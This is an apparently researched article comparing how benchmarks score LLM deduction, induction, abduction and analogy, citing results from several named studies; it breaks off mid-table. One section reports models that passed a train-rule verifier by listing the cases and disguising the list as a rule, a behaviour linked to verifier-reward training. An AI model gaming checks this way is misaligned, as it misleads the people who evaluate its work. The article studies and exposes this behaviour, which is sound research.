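A high overall score doesn't show that a model performs evenly across types of reasoning. Liu and colleagues attribute DeepSeek-R1's first place on LogiEval to "balanced performance across reasoning types", but their figures don't support this. DeepSeek-R1's scores range from 77.3% on abduction to 89.6% on analogy, a gap of 12 points, while the gap for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is only 8 points.

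The paper also describes Grok 3 and o4-mini as "near-random" on syllogisms, arguments that combine two statements about classes of things, such as "all bankers are cautious" and "some cautious people are rich". Grok 3 got 52% of these questions right and o4-mini 55%. The paper says the questions have five options, so a model that guessed would get about 20%. That is about 62 of LogiEval's 308 syllogisms, and Grok 3 got about 160. Grok 3 did much worse than DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which both got 73%, but it was right far more often than "near-random" suggests.

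Their account of the hardest questions is more puzzling. The researchers made a subset called LogiEval-Hard by giving the problems to Qwen3-30B-A3B, the same small model that had proposed the labels, three times each. They kept the 1,617 that it got wrong in most attempts. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking then answered 38% of these correctly:

| Type | Questions in LogiEval-Hard | Share of LogiEval-Hard | Share of LogiEval | Gemini's accuracy on LogiEval-Hard |
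|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deductive | 802 | 49.6% | 59.0% | 35.7% |
| Inductive | 508 | 31.4% | 19.5% | 36.0% |
| Abductive | 239 | 14.8% | 15.4% | 45.6% |
| Analogical | 68 | 4.2% | 6.1% | 52.9% |

The type scores correspond to 286, 183, 109 and 36 correct answers. These add up to 614 out of 1,617, which matches the published overall accuracy of 37.97%. The breakdown by format also gives 614.

Liu and colleagues write that errors were concentrated in abduction, which they say makes up 32% of "the hard subset". That would be surprising, since the seven models averaged 84% on abductive questions. If "the hard subset" means LogiEval-Hard, the figure in their table is 14.8%, slightly less than abduction's share of the whole benchmark. It might instead mean the questions that all seven models got wrong, which they put at 18.3% of the total, or about 1,140. In that case, all seven would have missed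 the same 365 or so abductive questions, but o4-mini missed only about 118. Inductive questions make up 31.4% of LogiEval-Hard, so perhaps someone confused "abductive" with "inductive".

Induction is the overrepresented type in LogiEval-Hard. Qwen3-30B-A3B, the small model used to select the hard questions, failed 42% of the inductive questions and only 22% of the deductive ones. The seven larger models, on average, scored higher on induction than on deduction. Which type looks hardest therefore depends on the model used for selection, and a score on LogiEval-Hard partly reflects the weaknesses of Qwen3-30B-A3B.

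### The same questions a year later

In *From 0-Order Selection to 2-Order Judgment*, a paper with the same first author, Liu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models, most of them newer, on 6,235 exam questions from much the same sources. Total scores ranged from 78.5% to 83.0%, hardly different from those of the year before. The paper gives no scores by type, so a reader can't tell whether the newer models fail on the same questions as the old ones, perhaps because some of the answer keys are wrong, or whether they have improved at one kind of inference and slipped at another. The 79.06% reported for Claude Opus 4.6 is identical to the 2025 figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That may be a coincidence, but it could also be a copying error.

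The researchers then rewrote some of the harder questions so that the model had to pick every true statement from a list, rather than the one correct option. The list included combinations such as "I or III is correct". The models scored between 5% and 38% on these questions, while 30 graduate-level volunteers averaged 79.5%. GLM-4.7, from the Chinese company Zhipu, had the highest score on the original questions and got 30% on the rewritten ones. GLM-5, from the same company, scored one point lower on the original questions and got 38% on the rewritten ones. Because the rewriting changed the form of the questions, these results are not evidence about types of inference. They do show that models with similar overall scores can score very differently on something more specific.

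### How often this happens

Results from larger question sets suggest that LogiEval is not an exception. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* tested 15 open-weight models and compared pairs whose overall accuracies were within five points of each other. The median gap in overall accuracy within these pairs was 1.24 points. When the paper compared the models separately on questions that required knowledge, reasoning or value judgements, the gap averaged about 5 points in the median pair.

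Part of that increase comes from how the gaps are measured. The gaps within categories are absolute differences, so differences in opposite directions don't cancel as they do in a total, and chance variation in the smaller categories adds to them. A firmer result is that 29.5% of all pairs of models changed order between questions on science and questions on art and sports, but that reflects subject matter. "Reasoning" is a single category in this scheme, so the results don't show whether profiles differ across types of inference.

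Moayeri, Balachandran and colleagues used much finer categories in *Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-Offs of Foundation Models* (2024). They had a model write out a solution to each of 46,000 questions from 12 benchmarks and name the skill that each step required. Three leading models of the time, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had overall accuracies within 0.4 points of each other, but Gemini was 18% more accurate than the other two at computing molar mass and 19% less accurate at applying constitutional law.

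Those two skills are the extremes among hundreds, and the largest differences in a long list are partly luck. To check that the differences were real, the researchers sent each question to the model that had done best on the relevant skills in all the other questions. This raised accuracy by about 3% over using a single model, and it should not have helped if the differences were only noise. However, the gain is modest, and it came from skills such as reading traffic signs and interpreting statutes, so it doesn't show whether dividing questions into four types of inference would work as well.

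An overall score also hides more on some benchmarks than on others. In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) examined 19 benchmarks using a measure they call Harmony, which is high when a model does about equally well on all parts of a benchmark. They found that Harmony varied widely between benchmarks, and they recommend reporting it alongside overall accuracy. Readers could then tell when to be suspicious of an overall score, but not which parts of the benchmark a model did badly on.

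### What a single score can and cannot do

A single score has advantages. Burnell and colleagues, despite their criticism, accept that it gives information "at a glance" and makes comparison simple. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* calls aggregate scores vital for tracking progress. A score based on 6,235 questions also varies less by chance than one based on 379. Researchers can also compute a single score without first agreeing on what counts as abduction, which helps because they often disagree about the labels.

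An overall accuracy score is enough for some rankings. If one model is more accurate than another on every type of inference, it will score higher overall on any test that gives both models the same mix of types, whatever that mix is. If its lowest score on any type is above the other model's highest, it will score higher even when the two are tested on different mixes. Comparisons between a current model and one from several years ago will often be like this. A researcher who only wants to know whether AI systems have become better at reasoning over that time can probably use the overall score alone.

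The total is a poor basis for choosing a model when the models' totals are close and the job is narrower than the test. Suppose the online shop wants a model to help its engineers work out what caused an outage. DeepSeek-R1 has the highest published total on LogiEval but the lowest abductive score of the seven models, getting 23% of those questions wrong against 12% for o4-mini. If those scores are right, and if performance on exam questions about explanations predicts performance at finding faults in a database, the shop would choose the wrong model by picking the one with the highest total.

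A minimum standard raises the same difficulty, because in a mean, strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. Suppose a hospital will consider only models that get at least 85% of abductive questions right. Qwen3-235B, which has the lowest published total, would pass and DeepSeek-R1 would fail.

Developers who use the total score to decide what to improve will also get a skewed answer. On LogiEval, raising the average analogical score from 87% to 100% would add less than a point to the total. Raising the deductive score by a point and a half would add more, so a team that wanted to rank higher would have little reason to work on analogy, even if its users needed it.

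An overall accuracy score is also not enough to decide whether a system should replace people or work beside them. Burnell and colleagues describe an AI system for breast cancer screening that did better overall than six radiologists but missed several cancers that all six had found. A clinic that saw only the overall result might have replaced the radiologists, but the errors suggest that it should have used both.

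## How deduction and induction are scored

A deductive conclusion either follows from its premises or doesn't, and a computer can often check whether it does. An inductive question usually has several answers that fit the evidence, so evaluators have to choose which to accept, even if they report deduction and induction separately.

### Marking a syllogism

If all bankers are cautious and some bankers are rich, then some cautious people are rich, but it does not follow that all rich people are cautious.

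The simplest measure is final-answer accuracy. Suppose the evaluator tells a model that all bankers are cautious and some bankers are rich, then asks whether some cautious people must be rich. The correct answer is "yes", but a random guess would be right half the time, and a model can also be right through bad reasoning. It might wrongly infer from the premises that all rich people are cautious, then conclude that some cautious people must be rich because rich people exist.

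An evaluator who checks each step would catch the mistake about all rich people. The other two steps are valid, so scoring the proof by its share of valid steps would give it 67%. That is too high, because a proof with one invalid step doesn't establish its conclusion. A correct proof could start with one of the rich bankers, say Ann. She is cautious because she is a banker, so at least one cautious person is rich.

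Before a computer can check the argument, someone has to translate it into logical symbols, a task called symbolisation. With B for "is a banker", C for "is cautious" and R for "is rich", the premises are

∀x (Bx → Cx)

∃x (Bx ∧ Rx)

The upper line means that for every x, if x is a banker then x is cautious. The lower line means that there is an x who is both a banker and rich. A translator who wrote ∀x (Bx ∧ Cx) for the upper line would have a proper formula, but it would wrongly mean that everyone is a cautious banker.

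A solver, such as the program Z3, then searches for a countermodel, a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. If there is none, the argument is valid. For the conclusion that all rich people are cautious, the solver would find a countermodel in which Ann is a rich, cautious banker and Bob is rich, reckless and not a banker.

Evaluators can also ask a model to build a countermodel, and they can accept any that works. This is hard to pass by luck, because only two of the 64 ways to assign the three properties to two people are countermodels here.

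A proof assistant checks a proof that someone has already written. The best known, Lean, dates from 2013. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that mathematicians rewrite their proofs as code that Lean can verify, which reduces the need for repeated checking by hand. A solver would accept the conclusion that some cautious people are rich no matter how the model reached it, but a proof assistant would reject the bad proof at the step about all rich people.

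### Models that judge validity but can't show it

A model can do well on final answers and badly on the other measures. In *LogicSkills* (Findings of EMNLP 2026), Rabern, Mondorf and Plank tested ten models separately on validity, symbolisation and countermodels. The questions use two-variable first-order logic, a logic of "all" and "some" whose formulas contain at most two variables. It can express "a human chased a donkey that chased it", but is simple enough that a program can always determine whether an argument is valid.

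Each validity question listed premises and six possible conclusions, and the model had to pick which followed. GPT-4o got 86.3% of these right but built a working countermodel for only 10.0% of invalid arguments. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 95.2% and 13.3%. Most of the failed countermodels were properly written but failed to show that the argument was invalid, usually because they made a premise false. In the syllogism, for example, making Bob a banker would falsify the premise that all bankers are cautious, because Bob is reckless.

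Rabern and colleagues wrote half of the validity and symbolisation questions with nonsense words borrowed from Lewis Carroll, as in "All raths are uffish". The models did about as well on these as on the questions in plain English, so they were probably not relying on knowledge of the world to judge validity, though it is unclear how they did judge it.

The study's two reasoning models, Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's o3, did well on every task. o3 scored 98.8% on validity, 95.3% on symbolisation and 98.7% on countermodels. The weakness is therefore in ordinary instruction-tuned models, which developers train to follow requests but not to reason at length.

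The researchers also trained a small Llama model on 100,000 examples each of symbolisation and countermodels. Its symbolisation score rose from 8% to 96% and its countermodel score from 0% to 23%, but its validity score fell from 37% to 21%. Most of the fall came from answers that never reached a conclusion. When the model did reach one, it was right about as often as before. So training in the skills a logic teacher would use to judge validity did not help this model judge it, and a single deduction score can mix abilities that developers would have to train separately.

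### ProofGrid and item response theory

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) introduced ProofGrid, a set of 15 tasks in which models write, check, complete or repair proofs. The notation is simple enough to explain in a short prompt. An automatic checker ignores minor formatting errors and reports the first real error, which helps distinguish a bad plan from a good plan carried out carelessly.

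Models that score similarly on final answers can differ widely when they have to write proofs. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek 3.1 scored within four points of each other on MATH 500, which tests final answers to math problems, but scored 35%, 94% and 49% respectively on one of ProofGrid's proof-writing tasks.

Models were also inconsistent in a way that a test of validity alone would miss. They often wrote a proof containing an invalid step, then rejected the same step when the researchers asked about it on its own. For example, a model might use the claim that all rich people are cautious in a proof, yet correctly answer that it doesn't follow from the premises.

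Arkoudas and Batzoglou supplement plain accuracy with item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. It uses the record of who answered which questions correctly to estimate how able each test-taker is and how difficult each question is. In the version they use, the chance of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty on the same scale, and a is the question's discrimination, or how sharply it separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly.

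Suppose two questions both have difficulty 0, but the first has a discrimination of 2 and the second has a discrimination of 0.5. A model with ability 1 has an 88% chance of answering the first question correctly, and a model with ability −1 has a 12% chance. On the second question, their chances are 62% and 38%. A correct answer to the first question is better evidence of ability, so two models with the same accuracy can receive different ability estimates.

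The method also shows where a test has stopped being useful. The information a question gives about a model's ability is a² × P × (1 − P), which is close to zero when the model is almost certain to pass or fail. Arkoudas and Batzoglou use this quantity to measure how well each task separates models within a given range of ability.

The estimates come from only 24 models, so those for individual questions are probably rough. The formula also gives each model a single ability, so fitting it to deductive and inductive questions together assumes that one ability explains performance on both.

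### Proofs of open problems

Every model tested failed ProofGrid's hardest tasks, but the study dates from May 2026, and AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. That summer, an internal OpenAI model solved ten open problems and then wrote each argument in Lean, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

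On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the Lean community certified it the next day.

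The community checked whether the code compiles, whether it proves the theorem it states, whether it exploits a bug in Lean, and whether the formal statement means the same as the informal one. The last check is symbolisation again. People have to make that judgement by reading the statement, because a flawless proof of a mistranslated statement would still pass in Lean.

These results show that AI can sometimes sustain a long deduction, but they are weaker evidence of how often it fails. Torres describes the Riemann proof as the product of months of expert-guided work, and the programmer Simon Willison noted in a blog post (Willison, 2026) that OpenAI had not said how many other problems its model had tried and failed to solve. A developer who wants to know how often a model's ordinary proofs contain a bad step still needs something like ProofGrid, run on current models.

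### Several rules for the same examples

Suppose an inductive puzzle has a hidden rule that turns *ba* into *bb* and *aba* into *abb*, and leaves *aab* as it is. At least two rules fit all three examples. Under the "neighbour rule", an *a* directly after a *b* becomes *b*. Under the "ending rule", an *a* at the end of a string becomes *b* if the string contains a *b*. Philosophers call this underdetermination. More examples would reduce it but not remove it, since someone can always invent another rule that fits.

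Evaluators can give credit for any rule that fits the examples, for correct predictions on new cases (called held-out cases), or only for recovering the rule the author had in mind. If the author used the neighbour rule, four possible answers would fare as follows:

| Answer | Fits the examples | Prediction for *aaba* | Prediction for *bab* | Exact recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour rule | Yes | Right | Right | Yes |
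| Ending rule | Yes | Right | Wrong | No |
| A list of the three examples, with all other strings unchanged | Yes | Wrong | Wrong | No |
| Neighbour rule, plus "an *a* after *bb* becomes *b*" | Yes | Right | Right | No |

Giving credit for fitting the examples is too lenient, because it accepts the list. Held-out accuracy depends on which new cases the author picks, since *bab* distinguishes the two rules and *aaba* does not. Requiring exact recovery is too strict, because it rejects the last answer, which handles every string correctly despite a redundant clause.

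*InductionBench* (Hua, Wong and colleagues, 2025) uses several of these measures on string puzzles of this kind. Compatibility is whether a model's rules reproduce every example it was given. Recall is the share of the true rules that the model found, and precision is the share of the model's rules that are true. The answer with the redundant clause would be compatible and have full recall, but its precision would be 50%.

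To make the right answer unique, they tell the model how many neighbouring letters can matter and give it enough examples to determine the rule. A solver that knew only the previous letter mattered could reject the ending rule, which depends on the whole string. It would still need an example containing *bb* to learn what happens to a *b* after another *b*.

This makes the puzzles easy to mark but changes what they test. When the instructions and examples allow only one rule, the answer follows from them, so a strict annotator would have to call the question deductive. Hua and colleagues count it as induction because the model has to find a general rule from cases, which is also reasonable.

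The best model tested, OpenAI's o3-mini, found 73% of the true rules in one group of difficult puzzles, but its rules reproduced all the examples in only one puzzle out of ten. An evaluator could truthfully report either figure. The overall compatibility score also depends heavily on how the settings are weighted. For o3-mini, it is 5.7% when the hardest settings get most of the weight and 33.9% when the researchers reduce their influence.

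The models studied did worse when given extra examples, although more evidence should make a rule easier to find. Repeating old examples did much less harm, so prompt length was not the main cause. Part of the drop may come from the measure, since a wrong rule can fit a small set of examples but fail on a larger one. All these models date from early 2025 or before.

### Running the rule

In *SLR*, Helff, Omar and colleagues (2025) give credit for any rule that fits the examples. Their puzzles describe eastbound and westbound trains by the colour, length and other features of their cars. The model has to write a rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car", as a short computer program. The evaluator runs this program on the trains to check whether it sorts them correctly, so no person or model has to judge the wording.

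Here are the percentages of puzzles solved by four of the models:

| Model | Basic | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100 | 90 | 72 | 46 |
| o3 | 99 | 93 | 74 | 45 |
| GPT-4o | 93 | 29 | 2 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

Running a rule does not show that it is general. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found that some models solved train puzzles by naming the eastbound trains one by one. The check accepted this, although it is the same kind of list as in the string example. In one case, GPT-5 made the list look like a rule by writing that a train is eastbound if it has this particular car, or that one, and so on.

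The researchers caught these answers by renaming all the trains and cars and running each rule again. "It has a red car" still works after the change, but a list of the old names does not. They found no such lists from GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 or Ministral, but many from GPT-5 and Olmo 3, whose developers trained them by rewarding answers that a program accepts. The lists were more common on difficult puzzles, with 458 in the upper ten levels and 40 in the lower ten.

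To test whether the training was responsible, the researchers trained two copies of one model. They rewarded one for passing the original check and the other for passing the check with new names. Only the first copy learned to write lists. Besides inflating scores, a lenient measure may therefore lead a model trained on it to produce the answers the measure wrongly accepts.

### ARC-AGI

Newer models get nearly perfect scores on the best-known test of rule-finding. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Only the answer for the new grid is scored, so the score measures held-out accuracy. In November 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the tests, listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. Ten models on its list have exactly 98.5%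 on ARC-AGI-1, so that test can no longer distinguish between the best models.

ARC-AGI-3 uses small games with no instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. GPT-5.6 scored 7.8% in July 2026, GPT-6 scored 99.95% in September and GPT-6.2 scored 100% in November. Several weaker models are good at grid puzzles but not at the games. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, scored 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in October.

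ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also compares how many moves players needed. GPT-6 Astra used fewer than the typical person on 96% of levels. Move count is a useful measure of induction because it shows how much evidence a solver needs to find the rule. If only total accuracy were scored, a player who understood a game after ten moves would get the same mark as one who stumbled through it in a thousand.

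Given these results, InductionBench's low scores are not reliable evidence of a limit on current AI. But the games also require exploration and planning, and their rules never change at random. A model could score well on them and still overgeneralise from messy records such as an engineer's outage logs.

### Does longer reasoning help?

Some researchers have found that reasoning at length makes induction worse. In *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025) gave eight models records of games such as chess and blackjack with secret rules added. The four reasoning models were worse than the other four at working out the rules. On one chess rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were right 55–65% of the time, while the reasoning models were right less than 25% of the time.

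Model size may explain some of the gap, because the DeepSeek reasoning model was a small 32-billion-parameter version and the Grok one was a "mini" model. Size would not explain why o3 also did worse than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o judged whether each answer matched the secret rule and may have favoured its own phrasing. On the train puzzles, which a program marked, o3 solved 78% and GPT-4o solved 31%.

Jin and colleagues explain the harm with a mathematical model in which each step of reasoning can correct an earlier error but also adds some noise. Beyond a certain number of steps, the added noise outweighs the corrections. The model is not specific to induction, and the same pattern appears elsewhere. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that accuracy often rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer. *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (2025)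 found that longer reasoning often went with lower accuracy on proofs, which are deductive.

*MMR-Life* (2026), which tested models on sets of everyday photographs, provides better evidence of a difference between inference types. Step-by-step reasoning lowered ordinary models' inductive scores and raised their analogical scores. Giving reasoning models a larger budget did not improve their inductive scores.

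GPT-6 Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games suggest that what a model retains can matter more than how long it reasons. When it could carry forward only its own notes, it scored 17.5% with low reasoning effort and 62.7% with the maximum. When the software also preserved its earlier reasoning, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, even with no reasoning effort.

More effort can also produce more bad answers that pass. On the train puzzles, GPT-5-mini wrote no disguised or open lists with low effort, 32 with medium effort and 84 with high effort. An evaluator who checked only whether the rules fitted would have counted all of these as successful inductions.

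Longer reasoning usually helped on the train puzzles, and where it hurt, the harm often wasn't specific to induction. So it would be wrong to conclude that induction calls for short answers.

### Different failures with the same mark

Accuracy gives a zero both to an answer that includes an invalid conclusion and to one that misses a valid one. Given the premises about bankers, one model might correctly conclude that some cautious people are rich but wrongly add that all rich people are cautious. Another might say that nothing follows. In *LogicSkills*, 58% of the wrong answers about validity included the correct conclusion and at least one that did not follow. A company that lets a model act on its conclusions should worry more about invalid conclusions than about missed ones.

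On the train puzzles, o3 and GPT-5 both solved about 77% but seem to have failed in different ways. Only 80% of o3's rules were properly written programs, so nearly all of those were right. GPT-5 wrote its rules properly 98% of the time, but about a fifth of all its answers were properly written rules that sorted the trains wrongly. Automatic software would reject a broken program at once but might run a wrong rule for months.

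Scoring by accuracy also makes no distinction between a mistake in deduction and bad luck in induction. A model that infers that all rich people are cautious could have found its error by rereading the premises. But if a model proposes the ending rule, its answer fits everything it was shown, and only a new string such as *bab* would prove it wrong.

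## How abduction and analogy are scored

The engineer at the online shop suspected that the 2:05 update had changed the setting that lets the database accept connections. A faulty security certificate installed by the same update would also have made the database stop responding. An evaluator who turned the outage into a test question would have to decide whether to accept the certificate as an answer, even if the shop's staff later found that the setting was the cause. A proof checker can't settle this, because either cause would explain the outage.

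People can also complete an analogy in more than one way, though they usually agree on which way is best.

### Producing explanations and choosing among them

Abduction has two stages, hypothesis generation (producing candidate explanations) and hypothesis selection (choosing among them). In their survey of abduction in language models, Salimi and colleagues take this division from the philosopher Peter Lipton, who described a reasoner as first producing a limited set of plausible rival explanations and then accepting the best. Peirce had used "abduction" for each stage at different times.

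The division matters for scoring because a question can remove the need for one of the stages. If the question lists a changed setting, a full disk and a failed network switch as possible causes, the model only has to compare them. If it gives only the logs, the model also has to generate the possible causes. A model that gets the second version wrong may never have generated the changed setting, or it may have generated it and chosen the full disk instead, and a developer would fix these two faults differently.

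Salimi and colleagues tested eleven models on nine datasets, some of which they used for both stages. The clearest comparison comes from DDXPlus, a set of medical cases. The best model, GPT-5.4, placed the right diagnosis in its top three 98.7% of the time when it ranked candidates from a list, and 63.0% of the time when it had to produce the diagnoses itself. All eleven models scored at least 35 percentage points lower when producing diagnoses than when ranking them.

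Part of that loss probably comes from the marking. Another model strictly compared each diagnosis with the correct one, and a doctor might have accepted some answers that it rejected. The list also gives a model the exact names of the diseases. I think the gap is too large for wording alone to explain, but it doesn't measure exactly how much harder it is to think of a disease than to recognise one.

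### Comparing an answer with a reference

Evaluators usually score hypothesis selection by accuracy. They often score hypothesis generation by comparing the model's explanation with a reference written by a person. Some measures count the words the two share, and others use a language model to estimate how similar they are in meaning.

Suppose the reference for the outage is "The update changed the database's connection setting." A model that answers "The update changed the database's backup setting" has nearly every word right, but backups have nothing to do with the outage. Another model answers "A new configuration value is making the server turn clients away," which means much the same as the reference but shares almost no words with it. A measure that counts shared words would score the backup answer higher. An answer that blamed the faulty certificate would score badly on any comparison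 with the reference, however well it explained the facts.

The choice of measure can change which model ranks first. On ART, a dataset of short everyday stories, Salimi and colleagues found that GPT-4o's explanations were the closest to the human-written ones on all three similarity measures. But when a judge compared each model's explanations with the human ones, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.1 70B did best, winning 71.3% of the time. On UNcommonsense, which asks for explanations of unlikely outcomes, DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest similarity score but won 54.5% of its comparisons with human explanations, while GPT-5.4 won 84.0%.

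### IBE-Eval: four features of an explanation

An evaluator can also score an explanation without a reference, by looking for the features that make explanations good. Dalal, Valentino and colleagues (2024), in *Inference to the Best Explanation in Large Language Models*, did this with a method called IBE-Eval. They gave a model a question with two possible answers and had it argue for each answer in if-then steps. They then measured four things:

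- Consistency is whether a logic program can derive the outcome from the proposed cause and the steps.
- Parsimony has two measures. Proof depth is the number of steps the derivation uses, and concept drift is the number of nouns in the steps that do not appear in the cause or the outcome.
- Coherence is how strongly the "if" part of each step supports the "then" part, averaged over the steps. A small language model estimates the strength.
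- Uncertainty is how much the explanation hedges, with words such as "probably".

Here is how two explanations of the outage might score. The coherence figures are invented.

| | The update changed the connection setting | The disk filled up |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | If the update changed the connection setting, the database rejected all requests. If it rejected all requests, it stopped answering. | If the disk filled up, the database probably couldn't write to its log. If it couldn't write to its log, a safeguard might have shut it down. If a safeguard shut it down, it stopped answering. |
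| Consistency | Yes | Yes |
| Proof depth | 2 | 3 |
| Concept drift | 1 (requests) | 2 (log, safeguard) |
| Coherence | (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85 | (0.7 + 0.5 + 0.9) / 3 = 0.70 |
| Hedges | None | "probably", "might" |

IBE-Eval combines these measures into one score, with weights fitted to a small set of examples, and picks the explanation that scores higher. Here it would pick the changed setting. But none of the four measures captures the timing, which is the engineer's main reason for suspecting the setting, unless the evaluator includes the timing in the outcome to be explained.

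On two datasets of everyday causes and effects, IBE-Eval chose the right answer 70–77% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers, acting as human judges, scored 90–100%. Consistency alone did little better than guessing, at 51–55%, because the models could build a valid argument for the wrong answer about as easily as for the right one, though their arguments for wrong answers needed slightly more steps and more new concepts.

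Hedging was the best single sign of a wrong answer. That is a little worrying, because hedging reflects how confident a text sounds rather than how well it explains anything. Training a model to score well on IBE-Eval might just teach it to hedge less. The experiments used GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, so the percentages are a poor guide to newer models, whose confidence may indicate accuracy better or worse.

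### GEAR: scoring a set of explanations

*GEAR* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues against picking a single best explanation, because philosophers disagree about what "best" means and several hypotheses usually fit the same evidence. Instead, the evaluator keeps asking a model for new hypotheses until the model has produced three bad ones, then scores the whole set on three criteria.

Consistency here means that a hypothesis agrees with every observation, which differs from its meaning in IBE-Eval. Generalizability is the share of new cases for which a hypothesis makes a definite prediction. Diversity is how much the hypotheses disagree about those cases.

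The engineer could make three further checks on the database. The hypotheses predict these results:

| Check | Changed setting | Full disk | Failed switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the machine respond over the network? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is there free disk space? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does the database answer a query typed at the machine itself? | Yes | No | Yes |

All three hypotheses fit the logs, so they are consistent. Each also predicts the result of every check, so each has a generalizability of 100%. "Something is wrong with the database" would fit the logs too, but it predicts none of the results, so its generalizability would be zero.

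GEAR has two measures of diversity. One, γ, is the average number of different predictions per check. There are two for each check here, so γ is 2. The other, β, compares the hypotheses in pairs. For each pair, the distance is

d = 1 − (predictions they share / different predictions they make between them)

The changed setting and the full disk share one prediction out of five, so their distance is 0.8. The distance is 0.5 between the setting and the switch, and 1 between the disk and the switch. β is the average of the three distances, about 0.77. If a model had offered the changed setting three times in different words, γ would be 1 and β would be 0.

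This is useful to an engineer because the checks worth making are those for which the hypotheses predict different results. But GEAR does not measure plausibility. The hypothesis that a mouse chewed through the network cable would score the same as the hypothesis that a switch failed, because both predict the same results.

In a study by He and colleagues, nine models produced 50,340 hypotheses for four sets of puzzles that involve working out a hidden rule for lists, grids or coloured objects. The models wrote most hypotheses as working programs, so a computer could check them. Only 35% agreed with all the observations. Larger models did not reliably produce more diverse hypotheses than smaller ones.

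The researchers also estimate that marking against a single correct answer rejects about 80% of equally plausible hypotheses. Whether that is unfair depends on the score's purpose. An evaluator testing whether a model reasons well should give credit for a reasonable guess that turns out to be false, but an engineer who needs to restore a database should not.

These puzzles would count as induction under the labelling rule set out earlier, so the results may be weak evidence about abduction. He et al. think the method could extend to explanations in ordinary language, but a computer would then need a reliable way to work out what each explanation predicts.

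### Using another model as the judge

Many evaluators avoid these difficulties by asking a language model to mark the answers. This is cheap and can handle unexpected wording, but the model can make mistakes. When Dalal and colleagues had GPT-3.5 choose the better of two explanations, it was right 43–63% of the time, which is close to guessing. Its choices correlated with people's at 0.31, compared with 0.64 for IBE-Eval.

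Newer judges can do much better if they have clear instructions. In the detective-game benchmark described earlier, Leelawat and Griffin had GPT-4.1 mark answers from 0 to 3, using a separate rubric for each question. For example, the correct answer to a question about exactly how a man died is that someone injected him with strychnine, so "He was poisoned" would deserve partial credit. GPT-4.1 gave the same mark as a human marker 87.4% of the time, and two human markers agreed 88.6% of the time. However, the researchers wrote the answers for this check themselves, and real answers might be harder to mark.

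Five computer science students also worked through the same eleven cases as the models, answering the questions again after each new piece of evidence. The overall score averages the final mark with the earlier ones, so solving a case early raises it. The students averaged 1.43, and the best scored 1.80. GPT-5 scored 2.10 and o3-pro scored 2.14. The sample of students is small, and the researchers' 95% interval for GPT-5 runs from the 86th to the 100th percentile of people.

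Leelawat and Griffin also tested whether the type of inference mattered. They had GPT-5 rate how much each question depended on induction, deduction and abduction, and abduction was rated highest on average. Over whole cases, none of the three ratings predicted how far the models were ahead of the students. This is some evidence against a special weakness in abduction, but it is not strong, because there were only 37 questions and GPT-5 was also one of the models tested.

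### AbductionBench

The largest test of abduction so far is from November 2026. Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues (2026), in *AbductionBench*, a project with the same first author as the survey, ran eight language models on 27 datasets from ten fields, including medicine, cybersecurity and detective stories. They sorted the tasks by whether the model generates or selects a hypothesis, and by how the evidence arrives:

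- In the 21 static datasets, the model gets all the evidence at the start.
- In the one passive dataset, the evidence arrives in a fixed order and the model answers again after each instalment.
- In the five interactive datasets, the model asks questions or runs tests, and its choices determine what it learns.

When the models answered directly, Gemini-3.8-Flash had the highest average, at 60.0%, and the small Qwen-3.5-2B had the lowest, at 25.4%. These averages combine multiple-choice accuracy with a judge's verdicts on written answers. They are also lower than they would otherwise be because the researchers left out datasets that current models already solve.

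The models did far better at selecting an explanation than at generating one. Their average score on ART was 84.5% for selection and 38.2% for generation. On e-CARE, a dataset of everyday causes, the averages were 82.8% and 47.5%.

One ART item shows why the gap may be misleading. The narrator's wife had a public holiday off, and the couple then spent a relaxing evening on the couch. The solver must choose whether, in between, they went cycling by a lake or had no time to do anything. Cycling is clearly the better explanation. But a model that had to write its own might say that they spent the day gardening, which explains the evening equally well but doesn't match the reference. The judge had to compare each answer with the reference, so it may have marked many such answers wrong. In the earlier survey, where a judge compared explanations for quality, the best models' explanations usually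 beat the human-written ones on the same dataset.

Tasks with several turns were the hardest. These are the percentages of cases that the four larger models got right:

| Task | GPT-5.6-Luna | Gemini-3.8-Flash | Gemma-4-31B | Qwen-3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
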